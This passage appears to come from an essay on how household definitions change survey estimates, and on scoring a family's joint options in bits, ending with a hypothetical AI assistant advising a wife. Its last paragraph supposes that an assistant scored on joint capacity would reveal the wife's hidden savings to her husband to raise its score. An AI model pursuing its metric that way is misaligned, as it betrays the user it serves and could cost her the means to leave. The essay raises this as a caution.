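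Surveys of wealth and farming need a full list of household members. Definitions of a household usually combine some requirement to live together with shared meals, pooled income or joint farming. In *Do household definitions matter in survey design?*, Beaman and Dillon (2012) tested how the definition affects the list. They randomly assigned four definitions in Mali, so that any consistent difference in the results would come from the wording rather than the families.

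Household definitions that stressed shared meals or joint production led to higher estimates of household assets and consumption than an open-ended definition did, according to an abstract that Bellemare, an economist who was preparing a survey in Mali, quotes on his blog. But the estimates per adult equivalent, which counts a child as a fraction of an adult, did not change. The most likely reason is that the longer definitions led people to list more relatives, whose assets and consumption were added to the household's total. Total farm production didn't depend on the definition, but production per adult equivalent did, as we would expect if the same production were divided among more people.

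Joint capacity is also a total, so a household definition that includes more relatives would raise it, just as counting a stranger raised the couple's score from 6 bits to 9. Dividing by the number of members keeps the score steady if the newcomers are about as powerful as the rest. But if one of them is a baby or a grandfather who can no longer farm, the average falls even though nobody has lost anything. The production figures from Mali show that averaging can create a difference as well as remove one.

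The definition of a household doesn't always affect survey results much. Villalba, Loos and Siddig (2015), in *Effects of household definitions on survey results*, compared three definitions among the Maasai in Tanzania and found no large differences in welfare indicators. They also found that a family often contained several smaller households, which a researcher could count separately. Counting them separately would affect a score of what the family can do together more than an average of its members' welfare.

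### An assistant that hears from one person

An assistant that tried to increase a family's joint options would usually have less information than these researchers, because it would mostly hear from whoever was using it. Suppose a wife tells it that the family could live in any of four towns and either farm or keep a shop, which makes 8 outcomes, or 3 bits. If her husband would refuse to leave home whatever she said, she can rely on only two of those outcomes, or 1 bit. If instead he is willing to move and has savings she doesn't know about, enough to buy a mill in any of the towns, the couple has 12 outcomes, or about 3.58 bits. Her list can therefore be too long or too short, and the assistant can't tell which from the list alone.

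Averaging across households won't solve the problem for an assistant that serves only one. Fiala and Masselus (2022) conclude that the choice of respondent may matter for getting accurate information about a given household, but not for analysing households in aggregate. The conclusion about aggregates can hardly apply to every question, since women and men in Nwoya gave systematically different answers about who decides. Where it does apply, mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out across thousands of families, but an assistant serving a single household has no other cases to offset a mistake about the husband's plans.

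"Who decides about money?" is ambiguous in the way that Acosta and colleagues found in Lodi. The assistant could learn more by asking who first suggested selling the cow last spring, and what would have happened if she had objected. These questions are about a single occasion, and they come much closer to what empowerment measures because they are about whether a different choice by her would have changed the outcome. The assistant should also ask whether she wants more say, since some of the women in Ghana did not want sole responsibility. To establish who belongs to the family, it would be safer to ask whose help a particular plan needs, since "who lives with you?" and "who eats with you?" may produce different answers.

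Asking the husband too would sometimes be a useful check, but Ambler and colleagues' explanation of the disagreement gives a reason for caution. A wife with hidden savings may have hidden them from him on purpose, and she may need the money to leave. An assistant scored on joint capacity would have a reason to tell him about the savings, because two people can plan better when both know what they have. Telling him would raise the couple's measured options, but she might no longer be able to leave.
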